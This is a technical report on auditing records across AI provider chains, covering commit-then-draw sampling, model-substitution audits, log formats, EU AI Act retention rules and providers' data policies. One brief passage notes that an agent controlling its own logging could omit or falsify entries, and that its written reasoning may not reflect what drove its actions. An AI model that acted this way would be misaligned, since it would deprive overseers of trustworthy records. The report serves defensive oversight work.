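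Providers lose this opportunity if they have to commit to their records before anyone knows which ones the auditor will examine. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this principle to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, when an outside company that the customer doesn't trust does the work. The company commits to its record of every training step before a random draw determines which steps the auditor will recompute. The recomputation is specific to training, but the sampling result applies to any fixed list of records.

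For a provider chain, the procedure could be:

1. Each provider closes its log for the period and publishes a commitment to all of it. (A hash tree would later let it reveal one record without the others.)
2. When all the commitments are in, everyone waits for the next value from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a fixed schedule.
3. Everyone hashes this value together with each trace ID to get R, and applies the threshold.
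4. The providers hand over the selected records, and the auditor checks them against the commitments.

This differs from ReplayAudit in two ways. ReplayAudit samples by position in a list, but one interaction may be number 4,000 in the gateway's log and number 90,000 in the model provider's, so an audit of a chain has to sample by trace ID. ReplayAudit also mixes the company's own commitment into the random seed. If every provider mixed in only its own commitment, each would have a different seed and their samples would again be independent. The providers need to share one seed, which could combine the beacon's value with all their commitments.

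A random number generated after the provider submits its log can replace a secret key, so nobody has to be trusted to guard one. The parties must still trust the beacon that generates the number. ReplayAudit's protocol uses drand, which several operators run jointly so that no small group of them can predict its output. Someone must also make sure that a provider can't submit several versions of its log and choose one after seeing the beacon's value.

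Xia and colleagues used a local random number generator in their main prototype instead of the beacon. They used the beacon in a separate run with 20 training steps, one of them fabricated. The beacon's value selected three steps, including the fabricated one, which the check then rejected. Since any given step had only a 15% chance of selection, the run shows that the mechanism can work but not how often it would succeed.

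Keeping every record until the draw requires more storage. A company with a million interactions a day and a daily draw must hold up to a million full records, compared with 10,000 for one that samples 1% from the start. Hourly draws would reduce this to about 42,000 if traffic were even. A company that has promised customers not to store their prompts could not take part. But because the participating companies have all kept everything, the auditor can apply the same rate to each of them, and every interaction she draws gives her a complete-chain record if every log contains it.

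### Records that are missing or do not match

A commitment fixes what is in a log but doesn't show that the log is complete, so a provider could leave out an awkward interaction before committing. Its neighbours' logs may expose the omission. In an example from Nikolopoulos and colleagues, a network drops a packet and pretends that it never arrived. The previous network has a receipt showing that it delivered the packet, so the monitor blames the link between them. The network that dropped the packet remains under suspicion, and so does the previous network, a business partner that can check the link and work out what happened.

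Similarly, if the gateway left the refund request out of its log, the application's log would still show that the request went out, and the model provider's would show that it arrived. The request would be completely hidden only if every company that handled it left it out. The weakest point is the link between the application and the shopper, because she keeps no log of her own.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states might check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, describes a log that the provider doesn't control. Devices attached to a data centre's network cables would hash all passing traffic and send only the hashes to the rival state, while the operator kept the data. The rival state could later pick a random subset of the hashes, and the operator would have to enter the matching data into a secure system on its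 own premises that releases only the type of result agreed in advance. The operator can't omit anything as long as inspectors can rule out cables that bypass the devices. This is still only a design, and the physical guarding it requires would be excessive for checking refunds.

Under the draft, an operator that can't produce data matching a challenged hash has failed outright. If recomputing the model's output gives a different result, this only triggers an investigation, because the cause may be a technical fault. According to the draft, a cheater may pass off evidence of cheating as a malfunction, but an agreement that treated every bug as cheating would soon collapse.

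Auditors of commercial chains would face the same dilemma over lost records. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 records, ten of which (0.1%) contain violations. If she tolerates 1% missing records, the provider can lose up to 100 without consequences, including all ten with violations. The tolerance for missing records therefore has to be well below the violation rate she hopes to detect.

### Auditors who pose as customers

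An auditor can avoid using customers' records by sending her own requests. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, designed such an audit to detect three things a model provider might do. It might cut costs by running a smaller model than advertised or by running the right model with less precise arithmetic, or it might bill for tokens it never generated.

The provider first publishes a commitment to its model. With every answer, it returns a commitment to the scores from which the model chose each token. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. As soon as she has an answer, she identifies herself and demands a proof. The provider must prove both that the committed scores lead to its answer and how far those scores are from the ones the advertised model would produce at full precision. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers. Cheaper models and coarser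 arithmetic cause large differences more often.

In tests on 1,500 prompts with four openly available models, a single check caught a substituted model 42% to 99% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. It caught less precise arithmetic only 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. Recording and committing to the scores slowed the service by 1% at most. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, but only audited requests need one. Guo and colleagues extrapolated a false alarm rate below one in 100,000, because a few thousand requests are too few to observe such rare events.

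The method assumes that the auditor is honest and that the provider can't tell her apart from its customers. A provider that recognised her account or payment card could serve her properly and cheat everyone else. A provider chain could make her harder to recognise, because if she goes through the shop's assistant, her requests reach the model provider mixed with those of real shoppers. She also has to trust whatever produces the proof. Guo and colleagues' method doesn't need special graphics chips, but in their prototype a secure enclave, which is a protected area of an ordinary processor, produces the proof, so the proof's security depends on that hardware.

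The provider has to store about 1 KB per token for every answer until the auditor can no longer demand a proof. For a million answers of 500 tokens each, that is about 500 GB. The auditor makes her demand immediately, so the provider can delete the data soon.

IMMACULATE doesn't produce a complete-chain record. The proof covers the text that reached the model provider, and a gateway may have changed that text after the auditor typed it. She could ask all the other companies for their records of her test purchase. That would give her a complete-chain record without exposing anyone's private data, but the record would be of a staged interaction and couldn't show what happened to a real shopper.

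### How many records the auditor needs

If a fraction v of all interactions contain a violation and the auditor examines n random records, her chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − v)^n

For a violation rate of 0.1%, a 95% chance of sampling at least one violation requires 0.999^n ≤ 0.05. This gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so she needs 2,995 records. For a small violation rate v, the number needed is about 3/v. The total volume of traffic hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so about 3,000 records are enough for a million interactions or a billion.

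Guo and colleagues also arrive at about 3,000 requests, but from different assumptions. They suppose that the provider cheats on 10% of requests and that a check recognises cheating only 1% of the time, so each check has a 0.1% chance of finding a violation. In the formula, v is therefore the rate at which the auditor's check finds violations, which may be far below the rate at which they occur. If comparing two companies' records reveals only half of the altered prompts, the auditor needs twice as many records.

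The 95% figure also depends on a single finding being enough to act on. To protect honest providers from false alarms, Guo and colleagues would audit 3,000 requests a day and tolerate up to three suspicious ones. A provider with a detectable violation rate of 0.1% would exceed this limit on only about 35% of days, but its chance of staying within the limit every day for 30 days would be about two in a million.

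When the log is a fixed list, Xia and colleagues give the exact probability for a draw in which no record comes up twice:

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

N is the number of records in the log, k the number of bad ones and s the number drawn. C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s records out of N, so the fraction is the share of possible draws that miss every bad record. With 10 bad records among 10,000 and 300 drawn:

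P = 1 − (9,700 × 9,699 × … × 9,691) / (10,000 × 9,999 × … × 9,991) ≈ 1 − 0.737 ≈ 26%

An auditor who reads 3% of this log will miss all ten bad records about three times out of four. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, she must read about 2,590 records, more than a quarter of the log. The formula holds only if the set of bad records is settled before anyone knows which records will be drawn, and the purpose of the commitments is to ensure this.

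An auditor might do better by drawing more heavily from records that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues tested this on training runs of 200 steps, five of which they had tampered with. They ranked the steps by unusual values in the company's own reports and calculated how many an auditor would have to draw for a 90% chance of including a tampered one. When the tampering was a wrong learning rate (which sets how much the model changes at each step), 19 steps were enough, compared with 74 in a purely random draw. When the tampering was skipped updates, the ranked draw needed 92 steps in two runs out of three, because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. Calculating these numbers requires knowing which steps were tampered with, and a real auditor doesn't know that. An auditor of refunds could reasonably draw extra records of large payments, but she should keep a purely random draw large enough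 to be useful by itself.

### Frequent faults and single events

Whether a 1% sample is large enough depends on how many violations there are. The table assumes a million interactions, each sampled with a probability of 1%. The auditor estimates the total number of violations by multiplying the number she finds by 100, and the last column gives the standard error of that estimate.

| Violations in a million interactions | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Standard error of the estimated total |
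|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 31 |
| 100 | 63% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 315 |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 995 |

If there are 10,000 violations, the auditor can estimate the total to within about 10%. If there is only one, she has a 99% chance of concluding that there were none and a 1% chance of estimating 100. A provider would have to commit 299 violations before the sample had a 95% chance of containing one. Violations in the same trace share one R, so they count as a single violation in this calculation. An agent that made 100 improper payments in one run would escape the sample 99% of the time.

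Random checks may still deter deliberate cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. At a 1% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain, so over £4,000 for a £40 refund. This does not deter accidental violations, and few penalties are large enough to deter a single violation that brings a very large gain.

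To investigate a single grave event, the auditor needs the companies to have kept its records for some reason other than chance, such as a rule to keep every interaction of that kind. Under commit-then-draw, she could also ask for a particular interaction if someone reported it before the draw, while every company still had its full log. She could check those records against the commitments, just like the ones drawn at random.

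## What the proposed record formats contain

Two companies that have kept the same interaction may still hand the auditor records that barely resemble each other, because model providers represent even a single tool call differently. Suppose the gateway can send the refund request to a model from OpenAI or to one from Anthropic, and the model asks to refund £40 on order 1187. Both companies write the call in JSON, a common text format for structured data, but OpenAI's Chat Completions interface and Anthropic's Messages interface arrange it in different ways:

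| | OpenAI Chat Completions | Anthropic Messages |
|---|---|---|
| The call | an entry in a `tool_calls` list next to the message text | a `tool_use` block inside the message content |
| Order number and amount | `arguments`, a text string that contains JSON | `input`, a JSON object |
| Why the model stopped | `finish_reason` is `tool_calls` | `stop_reason` is `tool_use` |
| The tool's result | a message with the role `tool` | a `tool_result` block in a message with the role `user` |
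| A 3,000-token prompt with 2,000 tokens from a cache | `prompt_tokens` is 3,000 | `input_tokens` is 1,000, and another field holds the 2,000 |

These differences can mislead an auditor. If she assumed that the shopper wrote every message with the role `user`, she would wrongly attribute the payment confirmation in Anthropic's format to the shopper. If she compared input token counts, she might conclude that someone had deleted two thirds of the prompt. The arguments would also have different hashes, since one format stores them as a string and the other as an object.

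### OpenTelemetry's fields for AI calls

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields in a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools. The span for a model call must include the operation (for example `chat`), the provider and, if available, the requested model. OpenTelemetry recommends adding the model that responded, the response ID, the reason the model stopped, the number of tokens and the server address.

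The conventions remove several of the differences in the table. The input token count should include cached tokens, even if the software has to add the provider's separate counts together, so the 3,000-token prompt counts as 3,000 in both cases. Software that receives the tool's arguments as a string should try to convert them to an object. In OpenTelemetry's example of a chat history, the tool's result has the role `tool`.

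The separate fields for the requested and the responding model are especially useful for auditing a provider chain. If the shop requested one model and the response lists another, an auditor can detect the substitution from the application's record alone. However, the application usually gets the second name from the response itself, so a gateway operator could hide a cheaper model by reporting the name the shop expected.

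The provider field is less reliable. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the shop's software may record the provider as `openai` when a different company's model answered. OpenTelemetry acknowledges this and asks only that the field reflect the software's best knowledge. It suggests identifying the real system from the model names and the server address. When an intermediary handles the call, the record should give the address of the server behind it, if available, but an application that sends everything to a gateway may be unable to find that address.

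OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and invoking an agent. These can contain the agent's name, ID and version, and a conversation ID. The conversation ID would help the auditor find yesterday's alleged promise of a refund, which has a different trace ID from today's request. Software should record the conversation ID when one is readily available, for instance because a model provider stores the conversation. A shop that manages its own message history has to add the ID itself.

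Each tool call gets its own span, which records the tool's name, the call's ID and, optionally, the arguments and result. The software that runs the tool usually writes this span. In the refund example, that software is the shop's application, so the span describes the payment from the shop's side. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tools that automatic recording doesn't cover. If the refund tool isn't covered and the shop's developer doesn't add a span, the trace shows the model requesting a refund but has no span for what the application did next.

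### Why the text is missing by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions have fields for the system prompt, the messages sent to the model, the model's answers, and its tools' definitions, arguments and results, but all of these are opt-in. OpenTelemetry leaves this text out by default because it is often sensitive and large, so storing it can be expensive and may conflict with regulations, and because a company may want to restrict access to it more tightly than access to its operational data.

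By default, the application's record of the refund would show that a model received 3,000 tokens and that a tool called `issue_refund` ran. It would not include the £40 or the earlier £15.

Companies that want to record the text can put it in the span. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable mainly where volumes are manageable and privacy rules allow it, such as during testing. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the span. The auditor then needs access to both stores, and the text must still exist when she follows the reference.

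A developer can supply a function, called a hook, to upload the text. The hook should run whether or not the company's sampling keeps the span, so a company that keeps 1% of its spans may still store the text of every conversation. That would help an auditor who draws her sample afterwards, but it undoes the privacy benefit of sampling.

The hook can also change the messages, for example by removing a card number. If the company also records text in the span, the span should contain the changed version. OpenTelemetry also lets software offer ways to filter or shorten messages, but it lists no field for model calls to mark such edits. An auditor who compares the application's redacted copy with the model provider's full copy would therefore see a mismatch and might wrongly attribute it to the gateway.

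### A vocabulary that is still changing

The conventions have changed often. According to Greptime (2026), which sells a database for this kind of data, the conventions used to record each message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search and piece together. Version 1.37 reorganised the chat history and renamed the provider field from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Later versions added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting models to tools, and for cached tokens, including a guide to calculating Anthropic's input tokens. Version 1.41 separated calls to remote agents from calls to agents running in the same program.

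Software built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old fields until its user opts into the new ones. The shop and the gateway could therefore both follow OpenTelemetry's rules and still record the provider under different field names. An auditor who searched only for the new field name would miss one company's records.

OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announced that the conventions for generative AI now have their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on August 21 the conventions still had the status "Development" and the repository had no official release. An index of the new repository had already counted 123 open issues in May. A company that adopts these fields now should record which version it used, because an investigation may take place years later.

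### A signed record of a whole session

OpenTelemetry's spans are designed mainly to help companies run their software, and they carry no signature. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format meant as evidence, which puts an agent's whole session into a single document that a company can sign and hand over. The first version appeared in February 2026 and a revised one on August 31.

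A record consists of a version number, an ID and a session. The session has its own ID, the names of the model and its provider, and an ordered list of entries. Each entry is a message, a tool call, a tool result, a piece of reasoning, or a system event such as a change in the agent's permissions. The refund would need at least four entries: the shopper's message, the tool call, its result and the assistant's reply. It would need more if the provider discloses any of the model's reasoning. If the provider encrypts the reasoning, the entry can hold the encrypted text, but nobody can audit it without the provider's cooperation.

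The draft defines these fields in CDDL, a language for specifying what a data file must and may contain. In the entry for a tool call, `name: tstr` requires the tool's name as text, and `input: any` requires the arguments in any form. The question mark in `? call-id: tstr` makes the call's ID optional. The last line, `* tstr => any`, allows any number of additional fields.

This flexibility makes it easier to convert existing logs but leaves the auditor with more work. Without a call ID, she can't be sure which result belongs to which call if the agent used the same tool twice. The arguments stay in the vendor's format, which is a string for OpenAI and an object for Anthropic. The token fields are all optional, and the draft doesn't specify whether the input count includes cached tokens.

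Messages have only two types, `user` and `assistant`. The `user` type covers input from people and from other agents. The part of the draft that matches fields to legal requirements also includes system prompts in this type. The shopper's complaint and the shop's refund policy could therefore both appear in the record as `user` messages. The recording software could add a field to distinguish them, but other companies might not recognise it.

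A company can also skip the conversion and sign a log in the vendor's own format, as long as it names that format. The auditor then has to convert the log. The draft lists format names for logs from Claude, Codex, Gemini, opencode and Cursor. If the company converts the log, the result depends on the version of the recording tool, so Birkholz and colleagues include an optional field for the tool's name and version.

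Much of the draft concerns agents that write software. It has fields for the code repository, the working directory and the lines of a file that the agent changed. Most of these fields would be empty in a record from a shop's refund assistant. Birkholz and colleagues have not yet used data from real sessions to test the part that records changed lines.

### What the signature covers

To sign a record, the company places it in an envelope that follows COSE, a standard for signing and encrypting compact binary data. The signature covers the record and a protected header, which identifies the signing method and the signer. A second header summarizes the record, giving the session ID, vendor, log format, start time and optionally a hash of the record, so that someone can read these details without opening a long record.

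The signature doesn't cover this summary, so anyone who handles the file could change the vendor or the start time there and the signature would still verify. The auditor should therefore take such details from the signed record. But the signed record doesn't have to contain any times, while the summary must contain a start time, so the unsigned start time may be the only one the auditor has.

Birkholz and colleagues require companies to sign the record only when the conversation ends or at defined checkpoints, and they warn that a signature can't reveal changes made before signing. A company could therefore alter the record unnoticed for a few minutes during a refund chat, or for three days if an agent works that long without a checkpoint.

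A signer could also backdate a record, or claim after a dispute that someone stole its key. To counter this, the draft relies on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is developing. The company registers its signed record with a transparency service, which adds an entry to a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The service then issues a receipt, which the company can attach to the envelope as independent evidence that the record existed by a certain time.

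SCITT can register many kinds of signed statement and doesn't specify what an AI record should contain. An agent record under SCITT therefore still needs a format, such as the one Birkholz and colleagues propose. An auditor also couldn't tell from a receipt for the model provider's record whether the gateway has a record of the same request.

### Adding the people in the conversation

A vCon ("virtualised conversation") is a JSON file that stores a conversation, its participants and any attachments. *vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) proposes an extension for AI agents. McCarthy-Howe also contributed to the draft by Birkholz and colleagues, and his extension embeds the record from that draft.

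In the refund case, the shopper and the assistant would appear in the vCon's list of parties. Their messages would go into the `dialog` section, and the assistant's tool calls and reasoning would go into an embedded agent record under `analysis`. The data sent to the payment company could be an attachment. Another attachment could state the legal basis for recording the conversation and the purposes for which others may use it.

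The extension records what the shopper saw separately from what the agent did out of view. This helps with privacy because, as McCarthy-Howe notes, tool calls often contain passwords and personal data that never appear in the visible conversation. Companies must remove these before sharing the file beyond its legal basis. He recommends a separate `analysis` entry for each tool call if a company expects to remove data, so that it can remove one entry and leave the others, and a single entry for the session if the file is for archiving. A company can also encrypt the agent's record for some recipients.

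However, removing a card number from a signed vCon invalidates the signature, because the signature covers the whole file. If the company signs the redacted version, the auditor knows that the company vouches for it, but the new signature doesn't prove that only the card number was removed. To check that, someone the auditor trusts would have to compare the redacted version with the signed original.

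### The standing of the drafts

Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF. An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months, and other documents can replace it at any time. According to the standard notice in McCarthy-Howe's draft, citing Internet-Drafts is inappropriate except as "work in progress". His draft expires on November 21, 2026 unless he renews it, and the August version by Birkholz and colleagues expires around the end of February 2027.

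Both drafts are labelled as intended for the standards track, but this is only a stated aim. The IETF's page for the vCon extension lists no intended status and no publication stream. To become IETF standards, the proposals would need support from the wider IETF community and approval from its steering group. An IETF working group has adopted the core format that the vCon extension builds on, but this isn't an endorsement of the extension. Birkholz and colleagues describe their work as a complement to ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard for AI system logging.

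A company might not use any of these formats, and two companies that use the same one might have implemented different versions. The table compares what each format offers for auditing a provider chain.

| | OpenTelemetry | Birkholz and colleagues | McCarthy-Howe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the parties | model provider as far as known, server address, agent | model provider; recording software (optional) | people and agents as named parties |
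| Link to the previous stage | trace ID and caller's span ID | no standard field; links only within a session | no field added |
| Exact input as received | opt-in, possibly filtered or changed | message text optional; tool arguments in the vendor's structure | visible messages plus the embedded agent record |
| Model version | requested and responding model | model for the session, optionally for each answer | model for each agent |
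| Sampling probability | in the trace headers | no field | no field added |
| Signature | none | on the record, but not on its summary | on the whole file; separate signature for the agent record possible |
| Redaction | before recording, with no field to mark it | configurable rules recommended | by entry, or by encryption |

A company could combine OpenTelemetry's links between companies with the signatures from the two drafts by adding the trace ID and its sampling threshold to the record that Birkholz and colleagues define, since their schema allows extra fields. All the companies would have to agree on names for those fields and make an exception to the draft's privacy advice, which recommends session IDs that outsiders can't link unless linking is needed.

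### The refund as three records

The following records come from the application, the model provider and the payment company in the invented refund case. An asterisk marks the fields that must match for the auditor to join the records, and an equals sign marks the fields she compares afterwards. The hashes are shortened.

The application's record combines its spans for the model call and the tool call:

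```
* trace_id                     0af7651916cd43dd84fe123456789abc
  span_id                      b7ad6b7169203331
  gen_ai.provider.name         openai
= gen_ai.response.model        model-a
= input_hash_sent              9c1e07
* gen_ai.tool.call.id          call_71
= gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"amount":40,"order":1187}
* payment_reference            R-88213
```

The model provider's record:

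```
* trace_id                     0af7651916cd43dd84fe123456789abc
  parent_span_id               00f067aa0ba902b7
  gen_ai.provider.name         anthropic
= gen_ai.response.model        model-a
= input_hash_received          e402b9
  input_hash_after_editing     77d3c1
* gen_ai.tool.call.id          call_71
= gen_ai.tool.call.arguments   {"amount":40,"order":1187}
```

The payment company's record:

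```
* trace_id                     0af7651916cd43dd84fe123456789abc
* payment_reference            R-88213
= order                        1187
= amount                       40.00 GBP
  status                       paid
```

The trace ID joins all three records. The tool call's ID confirms that the application acted on this particular request from the model, which matters if the agent issued several refunds in one trace. The payment reference links the application's call to the payment, and would do so even if the payment company ignored trace headers, as long as the application stored the reference next to the trace ID. If two payments turned up for `call_71`, the auditor would know that the shop had paid twice for a single request from the model.

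The amounts agree, so the shop paid what the model requested. The hashes show that the model worked from a different text than the one the application sent. The text had already changed when it reached the provider, which points to a change at the gateway, and the provider then edited it again. The provider's parent span ID matches neither of the other records, so the auditor also knows that at least one span is missing from her set. The missing span is the gateway's. She would need the text itself to discover that the £15 refund and the remark about store credit had disappeared.

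The two provider names differ because the shop's software sends requests to the gateway in OpenAI's format. The auditor therefore shouldn't use the provider name to join records or treat the difference as evidence of deception.

None of the three formats defines the input hashes used here. Birkholz and colleagues define a hash of the finished record, but two companies' records of the same interaction will never be identical, so their hashes can't match. The companies would have to agree to hash only the messages and to canonicalise them first, because the gateway's translation from OpenAI's format to Anthropic's would otherwise change the hash every time. They would also have to agree on a field for the payment reference, and the application would have to turn on recording of tool arguments.

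### Whether the content is true

A shared format makes it easier to notice that two records disagree, but not to tell which is right. If the application's record listed a payment of £40 and the payment company's listed £400, both could be valid files with valid signatures. Birkholz and colleagues state that a signature doesn't guarantee that what the signer recorded is true. McCarthy-Howe points out that the model name in a vCon is a claim by whoever recorded the session.

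The risk is greater if the agent controls its own recording, because it can then omit or falsify entries. The format proposed by Birkholz and colleagues has a field that names the recording software separately from the agent, so that an auditor can judge whether to trust it. But the company fills in this field too. Even an accurate record of the model's reasoning may be misleading, since the reasoning a model writes down can differ from what led to its actions.

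Agreement between records is also weaker evidence when one company copied its information from another. For example, the application might record `model-a` as the responding model because the gateway's response contained that name. If the gateway's record also names `model-a`, both records have the same source, and the auditor needs the model provider's record to check the claim. The other companies in the chain may have no independent record of what happened inside the model provider's own systems.

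## What laws and provider policies require to be kept

A model provider may no longer have its record when an auditor asks for it, depending on the law and the company's own policy. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. In a provider chain, these requirements cover the application, while contracts and company policy govern record-keeping at most other stages.

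### Three articles of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text of the record-keeping rule, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that each can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its day-to-day operation.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the company has to work out for itself which events are relevant. Article 12 does not mention prompts, tool calls, sampling, identifiers shared between companies or protection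 against later changes to the log.

Two other articles require companies to keep the logs. Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and brings it to market or into use under its own name. The Act calls this company the provider, but this report uses "system provider" to distinguish it from the model provider. It must keep the logs its system generates automatically, "to the extent such logs are under their control", for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work.

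Both articles allow other EU or national law, in particular data-protection law, to set a different period. According to the full text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires. A bank's AI logs may therefore last as long as its other compliance files.

### New dates: 2027 and 2028

No company has to comply with these articles yet. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed them by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and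 August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline.

The Omnibus leaves the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged, but it tells the Commission to specify where AI built into products can be exempt from parts of the Act because product-safety law protects people at least as well. These exemptions may affect Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the system provider's logging duties could shrink for some products. The deployer's duty in Article 26 would stay the same, but the deployer would have less to keep if the system generated fewer logs.

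### The refund chain under the Act

A refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, but suppose that it did and that the shop bought it from a developer that sells it under the developer's own name.

| Company | Role under the AI Act | Duty to keep logs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the application | system provider | logs under its control, at least six months |
| Shop | deployer | logs under its control, at least six months |
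| Gateway | supplier of a service | none in these articles |
| Model provider | supplier of a model | none in these articles |
| Cloud host | supplier to the model provider | none in these articles |
| Payment company | supplier of a tool | none in these articles |

If the shop had the assistant built and ran it under its own name, the shop would be both system provider and deployer, and only one company in the chain would have a duty to keep logs.

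That duty covers only logs under the company's control. The application's own log clearly qualifies. A gateway log probably qualifies too if the shop has turned it on in its own account, but Articles 19 and 26 don't require the shop to do so. The model provider's internal logs don't qualify, and only they could contain the prompt as the provider edited it. The shop could therefore comply with both articles by keeping a log that shows the £15 refund, even though the prompt the model received didn't include it.

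The Act relies on contracts to involve the other companies. Under the Omnibus's new wording of Article 25(4), a system provider needs a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the system provider needs to comply with the Act. The paragraph doesn't mention logs, so the companies would have to decide whether to include retention periods, trace IDs and sampling thresholds. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but a shop that ran such a tool as its own gateway would control the gateway's logs anyway. The cloud host may have no agreement with the shop or the developer, because it sells to the model provider.

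A company can also become a system provider by turning someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original maker then has to share technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

### What the standards add

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what the Act leaves open. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has drafted one on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1). The draft went out to CEN's members for comment (the "enquiry" stage) on May 28, 2026, and CEN lists its publication date as May 30, 2027, about six months before the first deadline. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that companies following it meet the legal requirements it covers. In the meantime, Spain's AESIA offers a non-binding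 guide to record-keeping.

CEN's draft counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so a log could record that a payment confirmation never arrived. If the system provider has identified a possible harm that is irreversible, the draft also says the logs must be kept until someone can identify and attribute that harm, which may take longer than six months.

The draft would be less useful for the refund itself. It defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, so overpaying a customer by £15 would hardly count. Under Article 12, traceability means that an authority or the system provider can verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The logs could be enough to verify both without showing why one customer was overpaid.

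CEN's draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. The vote on the draft of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ended on February 10, 2026, but in May CEN still cited it as a final draft with no publication date. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German technical association, summarises the ISO/IEC draft clause by clause. Under that draft, logs should cover routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Error entries should include retries and fallbacks, which would help an auditor work out that two refund calls appear because the gateway tried two hosts. The draft offers a sample data structure but doesn't require a fixed schema. Third parties may receive logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion, so an auditor of five companies might have to meet these conditions separately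 for each one.

Neither VDE's summary nor CEN's table of contents mentions sampling or joining records from different organisations. CEN addresses its draft mainly to companies that bring AI systems to market, and VDE likewise describes ISO/IEC 24970 as helping those companies. Two companies in a chain could each follow both standards and still keep records of different interactions under unrelated identifiers.

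### What model providers say they keep

Companies without a duty under the Act largely set their own retention periods. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as of May 22, 2026, and covers Amazon's in less detail.

| Arrangement | Abuse-monitoring logs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | kept for 30 days |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | no customer content; needs OpenAI's approval |
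| OpenAI, zero data retention | no customer content; OpenAI also stops storing responses for later use |
| Google, standard | 90 days |
| Google, special terms for designated models | 60 days |

The designated models include some of Anthropic's most capable ones, which Google also hosts. Ansari describes security certifications and identity checks for Anthropic's own service but does not say how long the service keeps prompts.

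Zero data retention is a contract term under which a provider does not store a customer's prompts and responses. The provider still has to count tokens to bill the customer. An auditor might learn that the gateway's account sent a request of 3,000 tokens at a certain time, but nobody could show her the text.

Google always records administrative changes to an account, but customers must turn on the audit logs that cover access to data. They can also have Google save requests to other companies' models, and the responses, in a database table they own. This works with regional endpoints (web addresses tied to one region) but not global ones. If the gateway bought the model through Google, the gateway would own the table, and the shop would have to ask the gateway for access.

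Ansari rates account identification and request tracing as "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already sells the necessary technology. The rating does not mean that the technology would withstand a company determined to deceive an auditor. Ansari's evidence is documentation, which shows what the companies promised in May 2026 but not what they stored or deleted. Companies can change these promises, and courts can order them to keep data they would otherwise delete.

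Abuse-monitoring logs also serve a different purpose from audit records. A provider can look for abuse without storing the shop's trace ID next to each prompt. Without that ID, the auditor has to match records by time and length, even if the provider still has the text.

### Records that expire at different times

Suppose the application keeps its log for six months, the gateway's logging is off, the payment company keeps payment records for six years, and the model provider's abuse-monitoring log contains the text of the refund conversation. The table shows what would be left of the conversation after different delays, for two possible retention periods at the model provider.

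| | Day 20 | Day 60 | Day 120 | Day 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | text | text | text | nothing |
| Gateway | no text | no text | no text | no text |
| Model provider, 30 days | text | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Model provider, 90 days | text | text | nothing | nothing |
| Payment company | payment | payment | payment | payment |

If the model provider keeps conversations for 30 days, the application holds the only copy from day 31 until the end of the sixth month. That copy still includes the £15 that the provider removed from the prompt. After six months, only the payment company has a record.

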